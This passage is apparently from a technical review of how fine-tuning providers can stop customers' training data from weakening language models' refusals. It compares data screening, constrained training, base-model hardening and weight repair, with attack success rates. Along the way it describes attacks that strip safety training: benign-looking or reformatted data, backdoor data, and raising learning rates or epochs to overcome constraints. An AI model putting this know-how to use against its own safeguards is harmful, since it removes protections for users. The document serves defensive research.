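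A provider can therefore do better by combining the two rules, refusing files above the limit and removing flagged examples from files below it. If a file contained ten harmful examples, removal would leave about one. The limit should be set as a share of the file as well as a count, because otherwise a file made up entirely of ten harmful examples would also pass.

A rule that refuses a file for a single flag is much harder to run. For 99% of clean 1,000-example files to pass, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless example in 100,000. The provider would have to set the threshold so high that the classifier flagged only blatant material.

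False alarms aren't really independent either, because they are concentrated in the files of customers such as Ayala, whose legitimate work involves violent text. A limit that suits most customers could lead to these customers' files being rejected every time.

### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly can weaken a model's refusals, even though they contain nothing a content screen would flag. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how training on each example would affect the model, regardless of the example's content.

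He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, made an early attempt with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They started from the gradient, the list of numbers that gives the direction in which training on an example would push the weights. If training takes one small step on example $z$ at learning rate $\eta$, the loss on another example $z'$ falls by roughly

$$\eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

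where $\ell$ is the loss that training tries to reduce and the angle brackets multiply the two gradients together number by number and add up the results. When $z'$ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, a large value means that training on $z$ would also make that harmful answer more likely, even if $z$ is a recipe or an arithmetic problem.

He et al. scored each ordinary example by the similarity of its gradient to the average gradient of ten harmful examples, minus its similarity to the same ten requests with safe answers. Without the subtraction, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did about as much damage as fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring. With it, the highest-scoring 100 produced an attack success rate of 66.5%, compared with 3.8% for the lowest-scoring 100, 13.0% for a random 100, and 65.8% for 100 explicitly harmful examples.

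Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or mathematics, so the researchers tested those formats directly, with 100 examples each time.

| Training examples | Attack success rate after tuning |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| Alpaca examples that ask for lists | 39.4% |
| The random examples, with answers in list form | 55.5% |
| Alpaca mathematics examples | 56.3% |
| Random examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 41.0% |

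Mathematics examples damaged safety the most. The result for reformatted answers is the most informative, because the topics stayed the same and only the layout changed. He et al. suggest that such examples may teach the model to open with something like "1." instead of an apology. They offer this only as a conjecture, but it fits the idea that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

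These results are for an old model, and five repeat runs often differed widely. They still show why a provider can't solve the problem by banning a type of content. A tutoring company has to train on mathematics, and many business documents contain bullet points.

He and colleagues also checked whether the safer examples were still useful. After tuning on the 100 GSM8K problems with the lowest scores, the attack success rate was 19.4%, less than half the rate for random problems. Accuracy on the mathematics test was 19.2%, against 21.0% with random problems and 18.4% before tuning. They describe the usefulness as similar, but the low-scoring problems raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.6 for random problems. These accuracy differences are about the size of the variation between runs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the safer data are as useful for training.

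### How DataShield scores an example

*DataShield*, published by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues in June 2026, uses activations instead of gradients. Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. The researchers found that a model fine-tuned on harmless data could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but its general tendency to comply had changed. They therefore set out to measure how far each training example would push the model towards compliance.

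They began with 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied and an answer that refused. They ran every pair through the model and averaged the activations over the words of each answer. For layer $l$, the compliance direction is the average for the complying answers minus the average for the refusals:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{comply}} - \bar{h}_{\text{refuse}}$$

Here $h$ is the averaged activation for one answer at that layer, and the bar marks the mean over all 100 answers of one kind. The researchers then picked the layer where this direction separated the two groups of answers most cleanly, which was layer 14 in both Llama models they tested and layer 19 in Qwen2.5.

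To score a training example, DataShield compares the customer's answer $y'$ with the answer $y$ that the original model would have given to the same request:

$$\text{score} = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot v$$

A high score means the customer's answer lies further along the compliance direction than the model's own. Generating an answer to every request would be slow, so DataShield uses the activation at the last token of the request in place of $h(y)$. Across seven datasets, average scores calculated this way had a correlation above 0.9 with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were, on all three models.

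For the main test of filtering, the researchers took 10,000 random examples from Alpaca and 10,000 from Dolly. They removed the 20% with the highest scores and tuned each model on the rest. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4, one of the three sets of harmful requests they used.

| Model and dataset | Before tuning | Tuned on all examples | Tuned after removing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
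| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

Filtering helped in every case, and usually more than the four rival methods, including He and colleagues' gradient method. Having a fifth less data explains little of this improvement, since removing the fifth that another method, GradSafe, ranked riskiest took Llama 3.1 tuned on Alpaca only from 61.75% to 58.25%. But only Llama 3 tuned on Alpaca came close to its original safety. After tuning on filtered Dolly data, all three models still complied with around half of the harmful requests.

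The Qwen2.5 result on Dolly may also contain a copying error. Its rates without filtering match those listed for Llama 3 under a rival method to the second decimal place on all three tests.

The scores were much better at finding safe examples. When the researchers tuned Llama 3 on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, its attack success rate was 1.5% with Alpaca and 2.0% with Dolly, both below the original model's 12.75%. By contrast, tuning on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard 3, a content classifier, ranked as safest produced a rate of 66.75%.

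However, a provider that kept only low-scoring data would change what the customer's model learned. In Dolly, the low-scoring examples were mostly classification, information extraction, and questions about a supplied text. Brainstorming and open-ended questions scored high, and high-scoring answers tended to be longer. A customer building a document classifier might lose little, but one building a creative assistant could lose the most important examples. Zhang and colleagues measured only safety, so it is unknown how much this filtering would reduce the model's usefulness.

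### Running such a screen in a live service

A provider already has most of what DataShield requires. It has access to its own models' activations, and if it does its own safety training, it should have material similar to the 100 harmful requests with paired answers that the method uses. The compliance direction depends only on the base model, so the provider can calculate it once and reuse it for every customer.

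The running time seems manageable too. On one graphics processor, DataShield took half an hour to score 10,000 Alpaca examples for Llama 3 8B. The method of He and colleagues took three and a half hours, and SEAL, which trains a separate model to rank the data, took 40 hours on two processors. Since fine-tuning takes minutes or hours, a half-hour delay is noticeable but not prohibitive. The experiments covered only models with seven or eight billion weights, and larger models would take longer.

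A service with many base models would probably have to score each file separately for each model. The examples He and colleagues selected using Llama-2-7B also weakened other models, but less severely. On Gemma-7B, they produced an attack success rate of 49.3%, compared with 34.2% for random examples. A second method, also named *DataShield* (July 2026), combines signals from several models because data that look safe for one may weaken another.

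Choosing how many examples to remove is harder. DataShield ranks examples but sets no cutoff, so a rule of removing the top 20% discards data from every file, even one that would have done no harm. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training on the whole file first and testing the resulting model. If the model passes, the customer gets it with no data removed. If it fails, the method scores each example by how far its gradient would lower a measure of safety, removes the worst-scoring examples and trains again. It rejects the request only if several rounds fail.

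GradShield kept the attack success rate below 6% in tests with varying amounts of harmful data, while preserving utility. Scoring takes about as much compute as one epoch of training. But using it undermines much of the original case for screening, because the provider has to do a training run, and has a harmful model on its machines, before it rejects anything. The method also needs an accurate safety test, and Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors and other attacks that could fool that test.

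None of these methods gives an innocent customer much to fix. One of the Dolly examples that DataShield ranked as most risky was a rambling, affectionate answer about what it is like to be a parent. A customer could hardly correct that, and refusing the whole job over such examples would be hard to justify. It makes more sense to remove them quietly, and newer work tries to remove less. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes selecting individual tokens, so a customer could keep most of an example and lose only the words that would weaken the model's refusals.

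## The case for constraining the training run

A provider that screens data has to decide which examples are dangerous, and every classifier misses some. If it constrains the training run instead, it can accept a file that still contains some of them and limit what the model learns from it. The same limits apply to every job, so the provider doesn't have to work out whether a customer is malicious, careless or innocent.

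A provider can constrain the training run because it writes the training program, while the customer supplies only the data and a few settings. Constrained training either adds a safety term to the usual fine-tuning objective, which has none, or alters the individual training steps. Nobody has to read the customer's file. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that this matters because privacy or contracts may keep a provider from inspecting data thoroughly.

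### Mixing safety examples into the customer's data

The simplest constraint is to add examples of safe behaviour to the customer's file. SafeInstr, which Bianchi and colleagues published in 2024, mixes in a small set of harmful requests with safe answers. The model then trains on two goals at once:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \rho\, L_{\text{align}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{user}}$ measures how badly the model fits the customer's examples, $L_{\text{align}}$ measures how badly it fits the safety examples, and $\rho$ sets how much the safety examples count. Weights that make refusals unlikely now score worse, even if they fit the customer's data perfectly.

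Lisa, another method from 2024, alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data, for example with 100 steps on the first and then 900 on the second. It adds a penalty that grows as the weights move away from where the previous phase left them, which makes it harder for one phase to undo the other.

Lisa and SafeInstr both work best when few of the customer's examples are harmful. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, most of them from the sentence-classification set SST2 and the rest harmful. They measured attack success rate as the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 flagged. With 5% harmful data, the rate was 34.9% after plain tuning, 13.1% with Lisa and 3.1% with SafeInstr. With 25% harmful data, the rates were 53.8%, 44.5% and 37.5%, respectively.

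A likely reason is that each method had only 100 safety examples. These outnumbered the harmful ones two to one in the 5% file, but the 25% file contained 250 harmful examples. A provider could add more safety examples, but it doesn't know how many harmful ones it has to outweigh.

Mixing may also do little for innocent customers. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven ordinary datasets. Attack success rates were 12–25% after plain LoRA tuning but reached 39% with Lisa, which helped only once the data contained enough harmful examples. The test crudely counted any answer without a refusal keyword as a successful attack. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) found Lisa slightly safer than plain tuning on clean mathematics data (1.0% against 2.1%). Lisa's effect on clean data therefore seems to depend on the dataset and the test.

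### Protecting the first few words of an answer

Qi, who led the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, later proposed a more selective constraint with Panda and other colleagues. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers.

Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. Making that version begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the figure to 2.1%, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. A model can therefore become much safer by learning a few opening words. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also find that safety training mostly affects early tokens in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety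 Learning*.

This makes the safety training easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and its probabilities changed most for the first few tokens. They therefore designed an objective that restrains those tokens more than later ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

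Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the customer's answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives that token, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model's probability, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the customer's examples. A larger $\beta_t$ keeps the model closer to the original at position $t$.

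The effect is easier to see in the training steps. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the customer's answer. This objective multiplies each push by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+r_t^{\beta_t}}, \qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

At the start $r_t$ is 1, so $w_t$ is also 1 and training proceeds normally. The push weakens as a token becomes more probable than it originally was. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token ten times as probable, the push falls to 48% of normal for the first token and 2% for the next four, but only to 89% for later ones. The model can still learn the body of an answer from the customer's data, but the data has much less influence on how the answer begins.

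The table gives attack success rates after plain tuning and then after constrained tuning.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% → 4.6% | 81.6% → 1.9% |
| Benign-looking examples | 79.5% → 8.1% | 83.6% → 9.1% |
| Backdoor data, tested with the cue | 90.9% → 10.9% | 82.3% → 1.9% |
| SAMSum (summaries of dialogues) | 23.4% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 2.4% |
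| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.3% → 2.0% | 2.9% → 1.7% |

The constraint mostly preserved utility. Llama 2 scored 98.5 on writing database queries with the constraint and 99.1 without it, so a model can apparently still learn a new answer format. The loss was larger in mathematics, where plain tuning raised Llama 2's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% but constrained tuning raised it only to 37.4%, about a quarter less improvement. The constraint did not lower Gemma's accuracy.

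The constraint is weakest where harmful behaviour doesn't depend on the opening words. *No, of Course I Can!* presents a fine-tuning attack that gets past protections limited to the first several tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses tokens by identity instead of position, selecting the 50 whose probabilities differ most between Qwen2.5-7B and its safety-trained version.

### Removing the part of an update that opposes safety

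When a provider mixes safety data into a job, the customer's examples and the safety examples can pull the weights in opposite directions, and the stronger pull wins. SafeGrad, which Yi and colleagues released in August 2025, removes the conflict through "gradient surgery". At each step, the program computes one gradient from the customer's data, $g_{\text{user}}$, and another from the safety data, $g_{\text{align}}$. If their product $g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{align}}$ is negative, the customer's step would make safety worse, so the program replaces $g_{\text{user}}$ with

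$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}}$$

It then adds the safety gradient, multiplied by $\rho$, and updates the weights.

For example, a model with two weights might have $g_{\text{user}}=(2,-6)$ and $g_{\text{align}}=(1,1)$. Their dot product is $2-6=-4$, so they conflict. The squared length of $g_{\text{align}}$ is 2, so the formula subtracts $-4/2=-2$ times $(1,1)$, which gives $g'_{\text{user}}=(4,-4)$. This vector's dot product with $g_{\text{align}}$ is zero, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss almost unchanged. With $\rho=1$, the final update is $(5,-3)$, whose dot product with $g_{\text{align}}$ is 2, so safety improves slightly.

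Simple mixing would have used $(2,-6)+(1,1)=(3,-5)$. Its product with $g_{\text{align}}$ is $-2$, so safety would have got worse. However, the surgery reduces progress on the customer's task to about 78% of what simple mixing would have achieved, because the product of the final update with $g_{\text{user}}$ is 28 instead of 36.

In real models, the conflict is much milder. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It was 0.02 for clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Even at −0.16, the surgery shortens the customer's update by only about 1.3%.

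SafeGrad's safety gradient is also more informative than that of SafeInstr, which trains on one safe answer to each harmful request. SafeGrad penalises the difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to every possible next token. With ten safety examples, SafeGrad had an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for a version of it that learned from the safe answers alone.

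When 5% to 25% of the data was harmful, Gemma-3-4B's attack success rate stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%. Accuracy on SST2 averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% after plain tuning. The method's GPU memory use multiplied by time was nearly four times that of plain tuning, partly because the method also has to run the original model.

These experiments don't show how well SafeGrad preserves refusals when customers upload harmless data. They used two classification tasks and school mathematics, and even without SafeGrad, fine-tuning on clean SST2 data can leave refusals almost intact. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly would have been a harder test.

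### Limiting rare failures

All of these methods try to keep a model safe on average. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, published in September, argue that an average can hide serious failures. For each safety example $i$, they measure how much less probable the safe answer has become:

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\text{original}}(\tilde y_i\mid \tilde x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid \tilde x_i)$$

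Here $\tilde x_i$ is the safety prompt and $\tilde y_i$ is its safe answer.

Suppose a provider checks two tuned models on 100 such examples. In the first model, $\Delta_i$ is 0.1 for every example, so each safe answer has become about 10% less probable. In the second, $\Delta_i$ is 0 for 95 examples and 2 for the other five, so those five safe answers have become 86% less probable. Both models have an average of 0.1, but a malicious customer who wanted help with one of those five requests would have a much better chance of getting it from the second model.

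Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the *share* of examples that get noticeably worse:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i>\tau\}\le\alpha$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. They set $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, so at most 5% of examples may worsen by more than 0.1. This kind of limit is called a chance constraint.

A count changes in jumps, and gradient training needs something smoother. The method therefore replaces each count with $\max(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0)$, which is never smaller than the count. With their setting of $\beta=10$, this simplifies to $10\Delta_i$ when $\Delta_i$ is positive and zero otherwise, so the constraint becomes

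$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\Delta_i,0)\le 0.005$$

This is still an average, but improvements on some prompts can no longer cancel out failures on others. It is also strict enough that at most 5% of the examples can exceed 0.1.

If the customer's next training step is within the limit, the program leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction needed to bring the step within the limit. In practice, it estimates the limit from ten safety examples at a time, so it can miss some violations.

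The researchers tested the method on files of 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They gave each model extra safety training before tuning it on these files. The table shows results for GSM8K, where utility is measured by accuracy on 200 mathematics problems.

| Model | Attack success rate: before, plain tuning, constrained | Accuracy: before, plain tuning, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35.0%, 63.7%, 36.0% | 17.0%, 63.3%, 26.7% |
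| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.6%, 68.1%, 54.8% | 25.0%, 30.0%, 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6%, 89.4%, 79.4% | 17.5%, 35.5%, 26.8% |

A constraint can only preserve the safety that a model already has. This one kept each of the three models about as safe as it had been, but none of them was very safe to begin with. In two of them, the researchers' own safety training had raised the attack success rate. The absolute rates may be too high, because the classifier, BeaverDam-7B, used a threshold low enough to flag a lot of answers.

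The loss of utility depends heavily on the task. On SST2, the constraint reduced Qwen3.5-4B's attack success rate from 54.6% to 34.0%, while accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. On mathematics, it reduced the same model's accuracy gain from 46 points to 10.

Entesari and Fazlyab also tested SafeGrad, other constraints and a repair method. With 5% harmful data on GSM8K, SafeGrad had an attack success rate of 41.5% and an accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 38.6% and 39.5% for the chance constraint. SafeGrad looks like the better trade-off for a careless customer with a few bad examples. With 50% harmful data, SafeGrad's attack success rate rose to 49.5%, so the chance constraint is better suited to deliberate attacks.

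### Hardening the base model first

A provider can also strengthen the base model before any customer uses it. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training, so that the model learns to give safe answers despite the disturbance. Booster simulates a harmful training step at each point in safety training and uses the update

$$g_{\text{final}}=g_s+\lambda(g_h-\tilde g_h)$$

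Here $g_s$ is the ordinary safety gradient, $g_h$ is the gradient from harmful data, and $\tilde g_h$ is the harmful-data gradient recomputed after the simulated step. The extra term moves the model's weights to values from which harmful training makes less progress. TAR repeatedly simulates attacks and trains the model to withstand them.

Hardening is convenient because the provider does it once and customers' jobs run as before. However, the protection has to survive whatever training comes later. In *TamperBench*, a test suite from February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested seven hardening methods on three models with about eight billion weights each. They searched many training settings for the most damaging attack that left the model's general ability largely intact, then scored the harmfulness of the attacked model's answers from 0 to 1.

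None of the seven methods withstood every attack. Booster and three others ended within 0.04 of the unprotected score on the two safety-trained models. TAR reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two methods severely damaged the Llama models' general ability and still left them highly harmful.

These attackers held the weights and could train however they liked, unlike customers of a hosted service. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After they adjusted its settings for this attack, Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Hardening could therefore help a provider that also limits the training run, although the benefit varies a lot between models.

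Nguyen and colleagues combined the two approaches in Antibody, released in March 2026. Before customers arrive, Antibody changes the model so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. During the customer's job, it also gives each example a weight according to the score

$$r_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x_i)}$$

If the model assigns a much higher probability to a standard refusal than to the customer's answer, the score is low and the example has little influence on training. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to one within each batch.

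In the following tests, a fifth of the data was harmful. The arrows run from plain tuning to Antibody.

| Model and task | Attack success rate | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 14.5% → 0.6% | 64.7% → 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 32.1% → 0.9% | 56.7% → 57.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, SST2 | 36.3% → 1.5% | 92.7% → 93.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 39.5% → 24.2% | 61.4% → 58.1% |

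Antibody did very well on classification and mathematics, where it often improved accuracy too. It did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, where Lisa had an attack success rate of 11.4%. The AlpacaEval result comes from a single run, but it matters because open-ended instructions are closer to the data that weakened refusals in the 2023 study.

Antibody's weighting also depends on the model recognising harmful requests. If the original model would readily answer a request, the example gets a high score even if training on it would weaken refusals. The weighting shares this weakness with content filters, although Antibody's hardening may still help.

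### Which settings a provider could fix

A method that works with one learning rate or number of epochs may fail with another. When Nguyen and colleagues increased training from 10 to 100 epochs, the attack success rate against Booster rose significantly, while the rate against Antibody stayed below 10%. Attack success against Antibody began to climb steeply at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, ten times the default. That setting is plausible, since their own safety training used a learning rate five times as high.

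Published comparisons do little to help providers find the safe range. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 24 defences for *SafeTuneBed* and found that more than 60% used a combination of datasets that no other defence had used. A provider would need to test a constraint on its own models, at the settings its customers can choose.

Microsoft's customers can adjust the epochs, batch size and learning-rate multiplier, so a customer could deliberately overcome a constraint by training for more epochs or at a higher learning rate. Others might do so by accident while trying to improve accuracy.

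The learning rate is the most obvious setting to cap. Most customers want a good model and don't mind what rate produces it, so the provider could choose the rate automatically from a range it has tested. The provider should cap the actual rate, because a cap on the multiplier doesn't help if the default rate changes between models.

Limits on training length are harder to set. The number of steps equals examples times epochs, divided by batch size. A customer with 15,000 examples and a batch size of 16 needs about 940 steps for one epoch, so a limit of 64 steps would rule out ordinary jobs. It wouldn't protect an unconstrained model either, since six steps were enough to break Llama 2's refusals. A limit mainly helps keep each job within the range where the provider knows its constraint works. Providers could allow more steps but fewer epochs for large files.

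Antibody's weights add up to one within each batch, so an example in a batch of its own always gets full weight, even if it is harmful. A provider using Antibody would therefore have to set a minimum batch size. It would also need a separate check for files that contain only harmful examples, because the weighting would have no harmless examples to favour.

The provider should set the strength of the constraint and make any safety data compulsory, because a malicious customer would decline optional data mixing like Nova Forge's. The same chance-constraint settings might suit many customers. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and $\tau$ from 0 to 0.2 on SST2, the attack success rate stayed between 30% and 35%, and accuracy barely changed.

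Even with sensible settings, a constraint can leave customers with worse models and no explanation. A company whose mathematics tutor improves by 10 points instead of 46 may blame its own data. A careless customer also never learns that its file contains abusive chat logs, which a rejection would have revealed. SafeGrad already calculates at every step how much the customer's data conflicts with safety, so a provider could record this figure and warn the customer when it is unusually high. The measured differences were small, so the warning would need testing for false alarms.

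Some customers will have good reasons to train for longer or at a higher learning rate than the policy allows. The provider could approve exceptions, as AWS does for content moderation in Nova, but it would then be relying on limits it had not tested.

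## The case for repairing the weights after training

A provider can repair whatever weights a fine-tuning job produces, so it doesn't need to limit the customer's training settings as it would with constrained training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a main reason for repairing models after training.

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, found that a constraint can do little for safety at the learning rates that make a model useful. They tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics mixed with harmful data, which made up a fifth of the total, and used Lisa, the constraint that alternates between safety data and the customer's data. At the lowest learning rate, the attack success rate was 52.3%, but the model solved only 4.0% of the problems. At the highest, it solved 24.7%, but the attack success rate was 77.3%,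 almost as high as after plain tuning (79.8%).

Repair also helps innocent customers whose fine-tuning damages a model. OpenAI and Microsoft would block that model, but a provider that repaired it could deliver it, and could run the same repair on every customer's model.

Providers don't usually consider the most obvious repair, which is to repeat the original safety training after every job. Huang and colleagues give two reasons in their survey of harmful fine-tuning. The safety datasets are large, so repeating the training would make each job too expensive, and the extra training could undo what the customer paid for. Researchers have therefore looked for cheap repairs that preserve the model's performance on the customer's task.

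### Adding back a safety direction

The simplest repair treats safety training as something the provider can add to a model. Subtracting the weights of a model without safety training from those of the same model with it gives a safety vector $s$, which the provider then adds to the customer's model:

$$s=\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{unaligned}},\qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\lambda s$$

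The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the repair. The method involves no training. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) say in *SafeTune*, a software library of repair methods, that repairs of this kind take seconds.

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced a repair method called RESTA. On a set of harmful questions, RESTA reduced the share that fine-tuned Llama 2 models answered unsafely from 33.6% to 12.2% when the fine-tuning had used adapters, and from 22.2% to 4.3% when it had changed every weight.

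The difficulty is choosing $\lambda$. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied RESTA with the same $\lambda$ to two customers' models, one tuned on harmful examples and the other on clean summaries of dialogues. Increasing $\lambda$ raised the malicious customer's share of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4%, but it also cut the innocent customer's summary score from 50.4 to 6.3. A provider that can't tell the two customers apart therefore has no good value of $\lambda$ to choose.

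A narrower repair adds only a refusal direction, which is much like DataShield's compliance direction with the sign reversed. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the tuned model's weights. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) calculate a direction once for each base model and package it as a rank-1 adapter, which anyone can attach to, or remove from, any model tuned from that base. They tested it on eight public variants of Llama-3.2-1B, which scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's safety-trained version. The adapter raised the variants' scores by an average of 8.5 points.

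### Projecting the customer's update

When a customer's job uses LoRA, the provider can edit the customer's update, $\Delta W = BA$, on its own. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, do this layer by layer. For each layer, they calculate how safety training changed the weights, and build a matrix from the result:

$$V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{unaligned}},\qquad C=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

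Here $V^{\top}$ is $V$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the update by $C$ mostly keeps the parts that lie in directions that safety training changed a lot, and shrinks the rest. Safe LoRA then compares the update before and after this step, and replaces it only if the two differ too much:

$$\Delta W \leftarrow C\,\Delta W\quad\text{if}\quad \frac{\langle \Delta W,\;C\,\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\,\Delta W\rVert_F}<\tau$$

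The fraction is the cosine between the two versions, so a higher threshold $\tau$ changes more layers.

The method assumes that weight changes along the directions of safety training are safe, but a projection keeps movement both forward and backward along those directions. An update that exactly reversed the safety training could therefore pass almost unchanged.

The published results for Llama-2-7B-Chat are nevertheless very good. The table compares plain LoRA tuning with Safe LoRA. Any answer without a refusal keyword counts as a successful attack.

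| Training data | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% → 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 (MT-Bench) |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7 → 49.8 (summary score) |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries | 9.7% → 3.9% | 49.6 → 51.0 (summary score) |
| Alpaca | 86.7% → 6.7% | 5.06 → 5.62 (MT-Bench) |

Hsu and colleagues projected every layer of the model fine-tuned on the file of harmful examples. The repaired model scored almost exactly the same as the original, which had an attack success rate of 3.0% and an MT-Bench score of 6.31, so the projection probably removed nearly everything the model had learned from the file. That did no harm, because the file contained nothing worth learning. For the model trained on the mixed file, they projected only seven layers, since projecting more reduced utility. They chose the stronger repair for the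 harmful file because projection changed the update from that file so much. A provider could measure this change too, but would need a rule for automatically deciding how many layers to project.

Safe LoRA did much worse when another group tested it. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three safety-trained models on mathematics mixed with harmful examples. The attack success rate averaged 43.5% without repair and 44.5% with Safe LoRA.

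### Pruning and perturbing the weights

Antidote sets some weights to zero instead of projecting the update. To find the weights that matter most for harmful answers, it runs about 2,000 harmful examples through the tuned model and scores each weight $w_j$ by

$$h_j=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}|w_j|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $D$ is the set of harmful examples and $X_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies. A weight scores highly if it is large and receives large inputs. Antidote then deletes the top-scoring weights, usually 20% of them for classification and 5% for mathematics. The whole repair takes about two and a half minutes.

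Antidote's improvement is modest. When a fifth of the data was harmful, it reduced Llama-2-7B's attack success rate from 79.4% to 64.6% on sentence classification, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. On mathematics, the attack success rate fell from 77.8% to 65.3%, but accuracy fell by about a quarter, from 21.9% to 16.1%. Repair did not make the model safer after tuning on clean data, where the attack success rate was 52.3% without it and 52.9% with it. The classifier appears to flag answers very readily, so the differences between rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

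It isn't clear that Antidote finds specifically harmful weights. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights using harmless examples instead, the attack success rate was only 1.1 points higher on average. Much of the benefit may come from disrupting important weights of any kind.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests the same thing. When they added random noise to a tuned model's weights, the model gave fewer harmful answers but also got worse at its task. At the strongest noise setting, its accuracy on mathematics fell to 0.7%.

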